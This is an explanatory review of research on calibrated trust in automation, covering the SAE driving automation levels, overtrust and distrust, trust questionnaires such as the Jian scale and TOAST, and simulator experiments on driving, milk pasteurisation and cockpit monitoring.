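# Measuring whether people trust automated systems appropriately

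## What appropriate trust in automation means

Trust in automation is the attitude people hold toward a machine that does part of their work for them, such as an autopilot, a plant controller or a car that steers itself. Research on it focuses more on whether people's trust fits the machine than on how much they trust it, because both too much and too little trust cause problems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review behind the field's most widely adopted definition, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Nearly twenty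 years later, *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) reported that some researchers still aimed for maximum trust whatever the technology.

Suppose a driver watches a video on the motorway while the car steers and controls its own speed. This is reasonable in a car with conditional automation (Level 3), which is designed so that the driver doesn't have to watch the road until the car signals otherwise, though local traffic law may not allow it. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver has to watch the road throughout, so watching a video is misuse. The driver's behaviour looks the same in both cars, so it doesn't show on its own whether the driver is misusing the automation.

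Knowing the level of automation isn't enough to tell whether the driver's trust is appropriate either. The Level 2 driver may believe that the car needs no watching, and so trust it too much, or may know the car's limits well and take the risk out of boredom. The Level 3 driver is using the car as its design allows, but may falsely believe that it will never hand back the wheel. The video shows only that someone has left the driving to the car. Whether that person's trust is appropriate depends on what they expect of the car and what it can do, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in measuring and comparing the two.

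### What the driver owes at each level

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. A level applies to the feature the driver has switched on, not to the car, so one car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 a few minutes later. The driver's role also depends on the design of the feature, not on what the driver does. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

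At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed. The person in the driver's seat must "constantly supervise" it, according to SAE International's one-page chart of the levels, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the person must drive when the system requests it. Walker and colleagues give an approaching work zone or motorway exit as typical occasions for a request. The person then has a reasonable time to resume control. Under the standard, if the person fails to respond, the car may fall back on a measure such as stopping in its lane. A Level 4 feature also works only under limited conditions, but nobody has to take over from it. If something goes badly wrong, even a complete loss of power, the system must bring the car to a safe state by itself.

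These duties change what a driver has to trust the car to do. At Level 2, the driver trusts it to steer correctly during the seconds when they look away. At Level 3, the driver trusts it to detect when it is reaching its limits and give warning in time, so a system that cannot drive through roadworks may still deserve a good deal of trust if it always hands over before them. At Level 4, a passenger trusts the car to stop safely without help. Walker and colleagues infer that overtrust is chiefly a danger at the lower levels, and that at Levels 4 and 5 the main and less serious risk is that people trust a good system too little and don't use it. They warn against reading their sketch of this relationship as a straight line. Their inference seems right about misuse, since a passenger has no duty to supervise, but it is less clearly right about trust, since a passenger can still believe a driverless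 taxi is safer than it is.

### Trust, capability and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter: where the outcome is certain, or where the person has nothing to lose, there is little for trust to do. (This is awkward for a field that works mostly in driving simulators. As Walker and colleagues point out, a driver in a simulator is never at risk of physical harm, so that an essential part of the definition goes missing.)

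Trust is too high or too low relative to the system's capability, which is what the system can reliably do in a given situation. Bad weather or poor maintenance can lower that capability, so trust that was appropriate in the morning may be too high by the evening, even though the person has not changed.

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the system, for instance by keeping it switched on or by not checking it. Many authors before Lee and See did not distinguish trust from reliance. Some defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and a few as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See organise these definitions using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme and reliance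 is a behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because if a researcher defines trust as reliance, everything else that makes people rely on a machine also counts as trust.

Whether people rely on automation also depends on things other than trust. An operator with several urgent tasks may leave a controller on because there is no time to do its work by hand. Another may trust the controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to set it up or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People sometimes knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Lee and See also cite work by Riley (1994) in which people relied on automation that they knew to be faulty. This can be reasonable, because someone who knows how a system fails can often work around it.

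Confidence in one's own skill can raise or lower reliance on a machine even when the machine stays the same. People with high self-confidence and low trust tend to prefer manual control. Lee and See report that when Kantowitz and colleagues (1997) studied a navigation aid for drivers, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was modelled on their own and was exactly as good. Anyone who judged the automation by those participants' preference for doing the job themselves would have wrongly concluded that it was worse.

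### Overtrust and misuse, distrust and disuse

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Some authors call distrust "undertrust", and Walker and colleagues at one point use "mistrust" for trust that is too high. Both overtrust and distrust are defined relative to capability, so a driver with little faith in a bad system does not distrust it in this sense, nor does great faith in an excellent system count as overtrust.

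Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the corresponding terms for behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effects on the people left working with it. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. They argue that false alarms often occur because designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition is present in one check out of a thousand, and the alarm always detects it but also sounds in 1% of normal checks. There will be about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who gives any single alarm a 9% chance of being true has trust that matches the alarm's capability, but may still ignore it, and this disuse may do great harm.

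Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as exact correspondence with a system's objective capabilities and, in a common shortcut, treat the absence of misuse and disuse as its reflection. This is a fine description of an ideal user, but it fails as a test because people can misuse or disuse a system for reasons other than poorly calibrated trust, and can have poorly calibrated trust without doing either. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* traces misuse and disuse to three kinds of error: operators may not notice that they can choose between automated and manual control, they may misjudge how well each option would serve them, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Only misjudgment points at all directly to trust that is too high or too low, and even then operators may have misjudged their own skill rather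 than the system. A driver who trusts a Level 2 system far too much may also supervise it properly all year, out of habit or for fear of a fine, and so have no misuse on record.

### Where a person's trust comes from

A trust score taken at one moment also mixes several kinds of trust. Walker and colleagues describe a three-layer model, which Marsh and Dibben (2003) proposed and Hoff and Bashir (2015) took up. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, a fairly stable trait that varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust is specific to one occasion and depends on the weather, the manoeuvre, the system's behaviour and the person's state. Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the particular system. It includes initial learned trust, formed before use from sources such as manuals and reputation, and dynamic learned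 trust, formed during use.

The layers matter because only some of them can respond to what the system does. If one participant rates a car higher than another does, the difference may reflect only the participants' dispositions and so carry no information about the car.

Walker and colleagues find the model useful but object that it does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers therefore use the terms interchangeably. They group dispositional and initial learned trust as expectations, which a person brings to the first drive, and situational and dynamic learned trust as calibration. During calibration, the driver repeatedly relies on the system to some degree in some situation, sees how it behaves, judges whether relying on it was appropriate, and revises a mental model (an internal picture of what the system can and cannot do). *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026)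 argues more generally that the frameworks borrowed from automation research to discuss trust in AI remain largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

In an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first session and was stable from the fifth, with no substantial declines. This pattern would look the same whether trust levelled off at the system's actual capability or somewhere above it. The study also found that limitations drivers had read about but never met on the road dropped out of their mental models, so trust may have risen partly because drivers forgot the reasons for caution.

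Surveys suggest that such forgetting would matter. According to *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023), drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control were more willing to use it where it does not work. DeGuzman and Donmez found that, among people who did not own cars with such features, those who understood the features better trusted them less. Their lower trust may well be more appropriate, but a survey cannot establish that without a measure of the features' capability.

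For this reason, Walker and colleagues want researchers to measure experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres. In their view, someone who has driven ten thousand kilometres of gentle motorway curves is still inexperienced.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw appropriate trust as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis, trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two match. People above the line overtrust the system, and people below it distrust it. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability, shown on the graph as closeness to the diagonal. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, trust stays nearly the same across a wide range of capability.

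Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions of a system or to particular moments. With high functional specificity, a driver may trust a car to keep its distance but not to stay in its lane. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust follows the car's capability from moment to moment, including when the situation changes, such as when heavy rain starts. With low specificity, the driver has one general opinion of the car and applies it to every function and situation.

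An invented example shows why all of these are needed. Suppose that a system handles 99% of situations on a clear motorway and 80% in roadworks, and that a driver expects it to handle 90% in both. The driver distrusts the system by nine points on the motorway and overtrusts it by ten in roadworks. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, these errors nearly cancel out, because the system handles 89.5% overall, only half a percentage point less than the driver expects. The driver's trust also stays the same when the car enters the roadworks, even though capability drops by 19 points, so resolution is zero and temporal specificity is missing.

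Another driver might expect 89% on the motorway and 70% in roadworks. This driver underestimates the system by about ten points in both settings and does far worse on average. But their expectation falls by 19 points in roadworks, where the system's capability also falls, so a passenger would probably prefer this driver there.

The average also depends on the mix of roads. If clear motorway makes up 95% of the situations, the system handles about 98% overall, and the driver who expects 90% now appears simply to distrust it. The driver still overtrusts the system in roadworks as much as before, and roadworks now produce about half of all failures despite making up only 5% of the situations. It is also unclear how to compare the two errors. They are similar in percentage points, at nine for the motorway and ten for roadworks, but the driver expects ten failures in every hundred situations,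 which is ten times the true number for the motorway and half the true number for roadworks.

This driver can overtrust the car without being careless. If a system handles 80% of roadworks and its failures are independent, it will get through three in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Many drivers will therefore have seen it only succeed there, and will trust it too much after drawing a sensible conclusion from their own experience.

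The arithmetic works only because the driver's expectation was a percentage. Researchers more often ask people to rate their agreement with statements, and no point on a 7-point scale corresponds to a system that handles 80% of roadworks. Lee and See's graph can't be used to convert the ratings, since its axes have no numbers. A scale from 0 to 100 has the same problem, because a person who marks 80 may mean only "I feel fairly comfortable". Ratings can show that trust fell when capability fell, which is some evidence of resolution, but not whether it fell far enough or which side of the diagonal it ended up on.

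A deeper reason for the mismatch is that a reliability percentage covers only a system's performance (what it does), while trust, in Lee and See's account, also rests on the system's process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Researchers can get a common unit by asking people how many roadworks out of a hundred they expect the car to handle. But in Lee and See's scheme, that expectation about performance is one of the beliefs underlying trust, not trust itself, so the comparison leaves out part of what it was supposed to be about. For many safety questions this is perhaps acceptable, as long as the researcher acknowledges the limitation.

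### What a calibration study has to state

Walker and colleagues ask everyone who studies calibration to make four things clear. One is how they measured trust in relation to the automation's performance, because a trust score that isn't compared with performance cannot measure calibration. Another is whether and how they link trust to reliance, because trust is an attitude, and a researcher who has recorded only behavior such as glances or braking needs to justify inferring trust from it.

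They also want to know how the study accounted for direct and second-hand experience, and for what they call perceived behavioural control over automation, which is the expectation that the system will operate the vehicle and that the driver can regain control if necessary. Two drivers may have the same modest opinion of a car's steering, but one may look away more often only because that driver feels sure of catching any mistake. A researcher who left out perceived control could wrongly conclude that this driver trusts the car more, when the driver is just more self-confident.

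Finally, the study should say how it characterises situations, which is perhaps the hardest of the four. The range and update rate of a machine's sensors give its situation natural boundaries, but Walker and colleagues report that there is no agreement on when a situation begins or ends for a person, or on when two situations count as similar. How situations are divided can determine whether trust counts as calibrated. Suppose the 80% for roadworks is the average of two equally common cases, 95% where the lane markings are fresh and 65% where old and new markings cross. A driver who expects 80% in all roadworks is perfectly calibrated if roadworks count as one situation, but wrong by 15 percentage points every time if the two cases are treated separately.

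Difficulties of this kind may help to explain the most contestable claim in the paper by Walker and colleagues, that calibration is in theory the objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability but in practice an assessment of that balance. By assessment they mean that researchers look at what a driver does and judge whether it makes sense. For example, a driver who gets ready to take the wheel when expecting a request to do so shows good calibration, and one who distrusts a car that drives safely and legally shows poor calibration. Neither judgment involves calculating a difference between trust and capability. They also argue that assessment gives more insight than objective measurement into how, why and when people use automation.

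This is a largely fair description of research on driving, but the recommendation is harder to accept. Judging whether someone's trust is appropriate requires a view of what the car can do and what the person's behaviour reveals, and two observers may differ on both. The driver who gets ready early might have a good sense of the car's limits, or might be nervous and get ready all the time. Telling which would require counting how often the driver gets ready when no request follows, which is a step toward measurement. The same paper also says that methods for quantifying trust often lack objectivity, and it asks for consistent scoring across evaluators. An unaided assessment seems unlikely to meet that demand.

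Measurement is also more feasible in some settings than the argument implies. Where an automated aid gives advice that is plainly right or wrong, researchers can score a person's reliance case by case. Driving seldom offers such clear cases, and even knowing a system's exact capability would not determine how its operator should behave. If a system handles 99% of situations, how often the operator should check it still depends on how serious a missed failure would be and what else the operator has to do.

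## Questionnaires and spoken ratings

The most common way to find out how much people trust an automated system is to ask them. Participants rate how far they agree with statements about the system, such as "The system is reliable", usually from 1 to 7, and the average rating is the trust score. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and found thirty measures of trust, sixteen of which rely on self-report.

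Researchers give self-report special weight because trust is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) even holds that trust cannot be measured accurately unless the person responds to a validated scale. Researchers who propose another measure therefore usually begin by showing that it agrees with ratings. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes how Yu and colleagues did this for hand position. Drivers who rated their trust as low kept a hand on the top of the steering wheel, while those who rated it as high kept their hands near the bottom. Researchers who infer trust from gaze, or who train models to estimate it from several signals, rely on ratings in the same way. Errors in the ratings can therefore carry over into the other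 measures, and when a rating and a behaviour disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

### Three questionnaires and a single question

Researchers use the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) more often than any other with a published source. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity". To get a single score, researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 7 for "deceptive" counts as a 1, and average all twelve.

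The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, has nine statements, four about understanding the system ("I understand the system's limitations") and five about its performance ("The system performs consistently"). None contains the word "trust", and Kohn and colleagues class TOAST as a measure of how trustworthy people think a system is, rather than of trust.

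The statements on understanding also make the TOAST total hard to interpret. Suppose one operator knows exactly where a poor system fails, and marks 7 for every statement on understanding and 3 for every statement on performance. Another thinks the system is good but has little idea how it works, and marks 3 for understanding and 6 for performance. Their averages are 4.8 and 4.7, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think they trust the system about equally.

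Körber's questionnaire (2019) covers more topics. Its nineteen statements, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), concern the system ("The system reacts unpredictably"), its makers ("The developers take my well-being seriously"), past experience ("I have already used similar systems") and automation in general ("One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems"). Scoring these parts separately lets a researcher distinguish what people think of the system from the experience and attitudes they already had. An average of all nineteen includes answers that shouldn't depend on how the car drives, such as whether someone has used similar systems before. Of all the statements in the three questionnaires, "A system malfunction is likely" is perhaps the closest to a claim that a researcher could check against the machine, although it gives no probability.

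The experts who review questionnaires for the database gave Körber's questionnaire 62% on a checklist of good practice and the scale by Jian and colleagues only 46%. Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) has since filled part of this gap. In one of its studies, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical diagnosis app, which had performed either well or badly in the past. On the Jian scale, mean trust in the car was 4.55 after a good record and 2.95 after a bad one, and the gaps for the other two systems were at least as large. The scale therefore detects a difference in performance, at least a crude one that people have read about,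 but this doesn't show that 4.55 was the right score for the car with the good record.

Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often measure trust with home-made scales, often with only one question, rather than with these questionnaires. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked drivers "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", and drivers answered aloud with a number from 1 to 7. Researchers can repeat such a question many times in a drive, but the answers are less precise and don't include the driver's reasons. Some researchers ask only whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last report. These reports can show that trust responds to events, but they don't measure its level, so researchers can't compare it with the system's capability.

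### Faults in the wording and the timing

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, tested whether the Jian scale biases responses and found that it skews them toward positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered. If the skew raises every rating by about the same amount, it has little effect on comparisons between two groups, but it makes claims about the level of trust less reliable, such as the claim that a group of drivers trusts its car highly.

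Another complaint is that statements about deception, integrity and underhanded behaviour attribute intentions to machines that have none. It's hard to know what a driver means by agreeing that a lane-keeping system is underhanded. TOAST avoids such language for this reason. But the objection depends on the system. In another study by McGrath and colleagues, some participants read about a shopping assistant that put paid listings first without telling the customer, which could sensibly be called deceptive.

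Researchers often adapt a questionnaire's wording to fit their own system. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated questionnaire. But keeping the original wording can also confuse participants. In the pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing gestures, some participants took "the system" to mean the stage set rather than the hand they were watching, so the researchers replaced "system" with "arm".

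Researchers also disagree about whether trust and distrust are one thing or two, where distrust means suspicion of a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of a single dimension. When McGrath and colleagues analysed answers to the Jian scale, most of the negative statements formed one group and the positive statements another, with "I am wary of the system" falling between them. Scharowski and Perrig had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. They likewise found two factors in a questionnaire designed to have one, and argue that trust and distrust are distinct. But two groups of answers do not necessarily mean two attitudes, because the statements expressing suspicion in the Jian scale are also the negative ones, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read could produce a similar split.

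The dispute matters for calibration because a driver who finds a Level 2 car dependable but stays wary of it has roughly the right attitude, and a single score does not show that combination. Someone who marks 6 for all twelve statements of the Jian scale scores 4.3, only slightly more than someone who marks 4, the midpoint, for all of them.

Finally, the questionnaire's twelve statements take time to answer, so researchers usually give it only at the end of a task, when people have to remember how they felt. Ebinger and colleagues think this explains a contradiction in earlier research on whether early or late failures do more damage to trust. Researchers who asked once at the end found late failures worse, perhaps because these were fresher in memory. Others added up ratings given during the task and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect this method was biased too,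 because after a late failure the task ended before people could give many low ratings.

### How trust changes with use

Unlike a single score, repeated ratings can show learning. Beggiato and colleagues used them to follow trust from one drive to the next, but measuring changes within a drive requires more frequent questions. Kraus and colleagues had 31 people play Tetris while a simulated Level 3 car drove. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven automated overtaking manoeuvres and gave participants a shortened Jian scale. Among participants who experienced no malfunction, mean trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the last manoeuvre.

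The other participants experienced a malfunction about halfway through the drive. The car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, and their mean trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06. One manoeuvre later it was back at 5.74, and by the end of the drive the groups did not differ significantly in trust. A takeover request early in the drive also lowered trust briefly. After a second request at the end, trust had not recovered by the last rating.

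Only the second request, and not the malfunction, left trust lower at the last rating. This is strange if ratings follow capability, since a Level 3 car that hands over in time is working as designed. The difference may be due to timing, because the experiment ended soon after that request. The questionnaire may also have affected the ratings. Some groups that experienced no malfunction showed a small, statistically insignificant dip at the same point in the drive, where the questionnaire was longer, and Kraus and colleagues suggest that the extra questions made people more critical.

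In their second experiment, with 47 participants and no takeover requests, Kraus and colleagues told about half the participants in advance that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors and cause a malfunction. They also explained how the car would then stop safely, and let these participants experience such a stop during practice. When the malfunction came, mean trust among uninformed participants fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. Among informed participants it barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. The evidence that this preparation protected trust is weak, because these groups had only eleven and twelve people and Kraus and colleagues tested each group separately instead of testing the difference between them. Informed participants also received both the explanation and the practice stop, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the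 two.

Informed participants did not start with significantly lower trust than uninformed ones (5.19 versus 5.33), which is a reason to doubt that they were better calibrated. If they had already allowed for a failure, and so had nothing to revise after seeing one, their trust should have started lower. Perhaps the bad news about the sensors and the good news about the safe stop cancelled out. Or perhaps the explanation made people less responsive to a failure when they saw one, which would be worse calibration.

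### Ratings, takeovers and gaze in one experiment

Ebinger and colleagues recorded participants' trust ratings and behaviour in the same study. Their 40 participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, each made three simulated motorway drives. Each drive covered 33 km and lasted about fifteen minutes. The car had Level 3 automation, and participants could watch YouTube on a tablet. The researchers told participants that they remained responsible for safety, but did not tell them about the system's limits. In each drive, participants rated their trust aloud eight times, 10 and 90 seconds after particular events.

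The first drive was in sunshine, and the car drove reliably. The second was in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times. To make up for the absence of physical danger in a simulator, participants were also led to believe that half their payment depended on how well the second drive went, although everyone received the full amount. Mean trust was 5.72 in the low-risk first drive and 3.77 in the high-risk second drive. Participants took manual control 1.32 times on average in the first and 3.32 times in the second, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

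The effects are large, and all three measures moved in the direction that calibration would require, which is better evidence than a change in ratings alone. But the averages don't show whether the drivers who lowered their ratings most also watched the road most.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in trust was due to the rain, the swerves or the money, since all three came together. Ebinger and colleagues describe the difference between the drives as one of risk, but the car also drove worse in the second, so its capability fell too. Insofar as drivers trusted the car less because it swerved, their trust was following its capability. Having more money to lose is a good reason to check a system more often, but it does not make the system less capable.

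All participants made the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order cannot explain the fall in trust, because trust normally grows with use and the order should therefore have raised trust in the second drive. But the order could also have lowered it. A slight swerve may well be more alarming after fifteen minutes of flawless driving than to someone who has just sat down, and if so, the fixed order exaggerated the fall. The study could have settled this only if half the participants had started with the high-risk drive.

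In the third drive the car failed twice, each time swerving strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced the failures early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. Only the participants with early failures had much time to recover. Their trust fell after the first failure but was already rising 10 seconds after the end of the second, which is surprising because the car had just swerved again. It kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. These participants watched the road more after the failure and then less, and by the end their monitoring did not differ significantly from its starting level. Gaze seemed to return to normal faster than trust did, but the comparison is rough because Ebinger and colleagues measured gaze in one-minute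 blocks that did not line up with every failure.

Ebinger and colleagues report that trust recovered fully, but they regard the slow recovery as a drawback because drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime. They also take the quick changes in trust as a sign of high temporal specificity, and so of good calibration. They are right in one sense, because the simulated car did drive reliably after the second failure, but the drivers had no way of knowing that it would. Nobody had told them what caused the swerves or that anyone had fixed the fault.

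The drivers did know that the car had driven the remaining 23.6 km without trouble. But a car that swerves at random, on average twice every 33 km, will still complete 23.6 km without a swerve about 24% of the time. A clean stretch of that length is therefore only weak evidence that such a fault has gone, and a driver who returned to the earlier level of trust because of it probably trusted the car too much. A full recovery of trust would be easier to justify if the driver had expected occasional failures from the start, or had learned that the cause was temporary.

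### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Petkac and colleagues compared trust ratings with hand position in 25 drivers, some given instructions for Level 2 automation and the rest for Level 3. The simulated car behaved identically for both groups. Each driver went through eight near misses, and the researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top) at five moments around each collision alert. Level 2 drivers averaged 3.60 and Level 3 drivers 2.45. On the Jian scale, however, Level 2 drivers scored 3.56 and Level 3 drivers 3.70, and a second trust questionnaire showed no significant difference either. The researchers conclude that Level 2 drivers trusted the car less and that the questionnaires may not have detected the difference, perhaps because drivers' memories had faded by the time they answered.

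A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told the Level 2 drivers, but not the Level 3 drivers, to keep their hands on the steering wheel. A driver who trusted the car completely but followed this instruction would have scored high on the hand scale and so seemed to distrust the car. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with instructions may account for some of the difference. Also, within the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, although a higher hand position is supposed to indicate more distrust.

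The questionnaires may even have been the more accurate measure. Both groups used the same car with the same capability, so their trust should have been roughly similar if both had judged it well. But with only 25 drivers, finding no difference is not strong evidence that there was none.

### When a change in ratings counts as calibration

Comparing trust with capability is easier when researchers set the capability themselves. Porter and Fealing had 294 people sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings online, with an automated aid that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Participants filled in TOAST at the start, after rounds in which they chose case by case whether to use the aid, and after later rounds in which they had to make that choice for four cases at once. During the case-by-case rounds, trust fell among people with the 60% aid and stayed about the same among people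 with the 90% aid, which is some evidence of resolution. During the later rounds, it fell in both groups, although neither aid had become less accurate.

If trust falls while capability stays the same, trust cannot have matched capability both before and after the fall. It may have been too high at first or too low at the end, and the scores do not show which. The final TOAST scores were also almost uncorrelated with Porter and Fealing's measure of how reliance on the aid changed as the penalty for errors rose (r = −0.03).

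Some researchers measure calibration separately from trust. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* measures trust with TOAST and calibration by scoring how well people accept an aid's advice when they should and reject it when they should not. The calibration score is strictly a measure of reliance, but unlike a rating, it depends on whether the aid was right.

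The same reasoning applies to the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' first experiment who experienced no malfunction. Their car drove no better at the seventh manoeuvre than at the first, yet their trust rose by 0.84 points. The rise made their trust better calibrated only if they had trusted the car too little at first. People new to automated driving may well start with too little trust, but if these drivers' initial rating of 4.88 was already about right, the rise led them to overtrust the car.

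## Experiments in simulated control rooms and cockpits

A researcher who says that a driver trusts a car too much has to estimate both the driver's trust and the car's capability, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the car will be at the next roadworks. In a simulated factory or cockpit, only trust has to be estimated. The experimenter programs the faults, choosing their size and frequency, and can then see whether trust changes with them. Kohn and colleagues trace the serious empirical study of trust in automation to early work of this kind by Muir, Moray and Lee, who changed a machine's reliability in the middle of a task and recorded both ratings and behaviour. Simulator studies of driving still use this basic method.

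### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996) and Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk enters through a pump and passes through a heater, and the operator tries to keep as much of it as possible within a narrow temperature range. Milk that is too cool goes through again, and overheated milk is wasted. Operators could switch between automatic and manual control of the equipment during a run. At times the program made a pump deliver more or less milk than it was set to. Operators repeatedly rated their trust in the automation, while the computer recorded when they used it. Kohn and colleagues mention that operators in one pasteurisation experiment could earn performance bonuses, which gave them something to lose, as the definition of trust requires.

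In Muir and Moray's two experiments, operators used the automation when they reported trusting it and preferred manual control when they did not. The more trust they reported, the less they monitored the automation. Their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought it was, and fell at any sign of incompetence, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

This last reaction may not have been a mistake. The plant was working as well as before, so trust in the plant as a whole should have stayed the same. But the faulty component was inaccurate, and an operator who noticed had learned something that might matter in a later run. So even an experimenter who controls every fault has to decide whether to compare trust with the capability of one component or of the whole system.

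Muir and Moray also found that when people lost trust in one function of a component, they trusted another function of the same component less, but did not lose trust in a separate component. In Lee and See's terms, trust had some functional specificity, though only down to the level of the component.

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes over time, using a statistical model that predicted trust from its earlier level, the plant's performance and the size of any fault. Trust had inertia, taking time to fall after a fault appeared and to recover after it was gone. Some inertia is sensible, because one good run after a fault is weak evidence that the system is reliable again. But a trust rating taken soon after the system's capability changes will look badly calibrated, even if the operator would reach a suitable level a few runs later.

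Trust alone did not explain when operators switched to manual control, so Lee and Moray (1994) also asked them how confident they were in their own ability to run the plant by hand. Operators generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control when the opposite was true. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias toward manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers.

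This finding limits what a switch between automatic and manual control can reveal about calibration, because it shows only which option the operator expected to do better. Suppose that a controller keeps 90% of the milk within the right temperatures and that an operator working by hand would keep 80%. An operator who expects 70% from the controller and 60% from manual work will rightly choose the controller, despite underestimating it by 20 points. Another operator, who expects 88% from the controller and 92% from manual work, will wrongly turn the controller off, despite underestimating it by only 2 points. A researcher who judged calibration by these choices would wrongly conclude that the first operator's trust was better calibrated.

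Other researchers have had more success confirming the link between trust and use than confirming Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. *The dynamics of trust* describes two other simulated process-control experiments, which compared automated partners with human ones in equivalent situations. It reports that for both kinds of partner, trust was related in the same way to how people divided the work, but the relationship was weaker for human partners.

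As trust in a machine develops, it may rest on predictability (the machine behaves consistently), dependability (people have found they can rely on it) or faith (people believe it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen). According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, Muir and Moray expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, but their results suggested the opposite order. Jieun Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as a failed replication. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe an attempt to repeat the whole study and call for further replications.

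The undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. Perhaps people now start with more trust in automation, or less confidence in running a plant by hand. Either way, a typical rate of use from the 1990s is a poor baseline for deciding whether somebody today relies on automation too much.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

Aviation researchers call it complacency when pilots leave an autopilot on and stop watching it. This is a more common worry than pilots turning an autopilot off because they have stopped trusting it, which seldom happens. The coding manual for NASA's voluntary incident reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By this definition, complacent pilots watch too little because they believe something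 about the system that the evidence does not support, so a pilot who stops watching out of exhaustion does not qualify.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, set out to produce complacency in the laboratory. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if later encounters are the same. They therefore expected people to become more complacent with automation that always fails at the same rate than with automation whose reliability varies.

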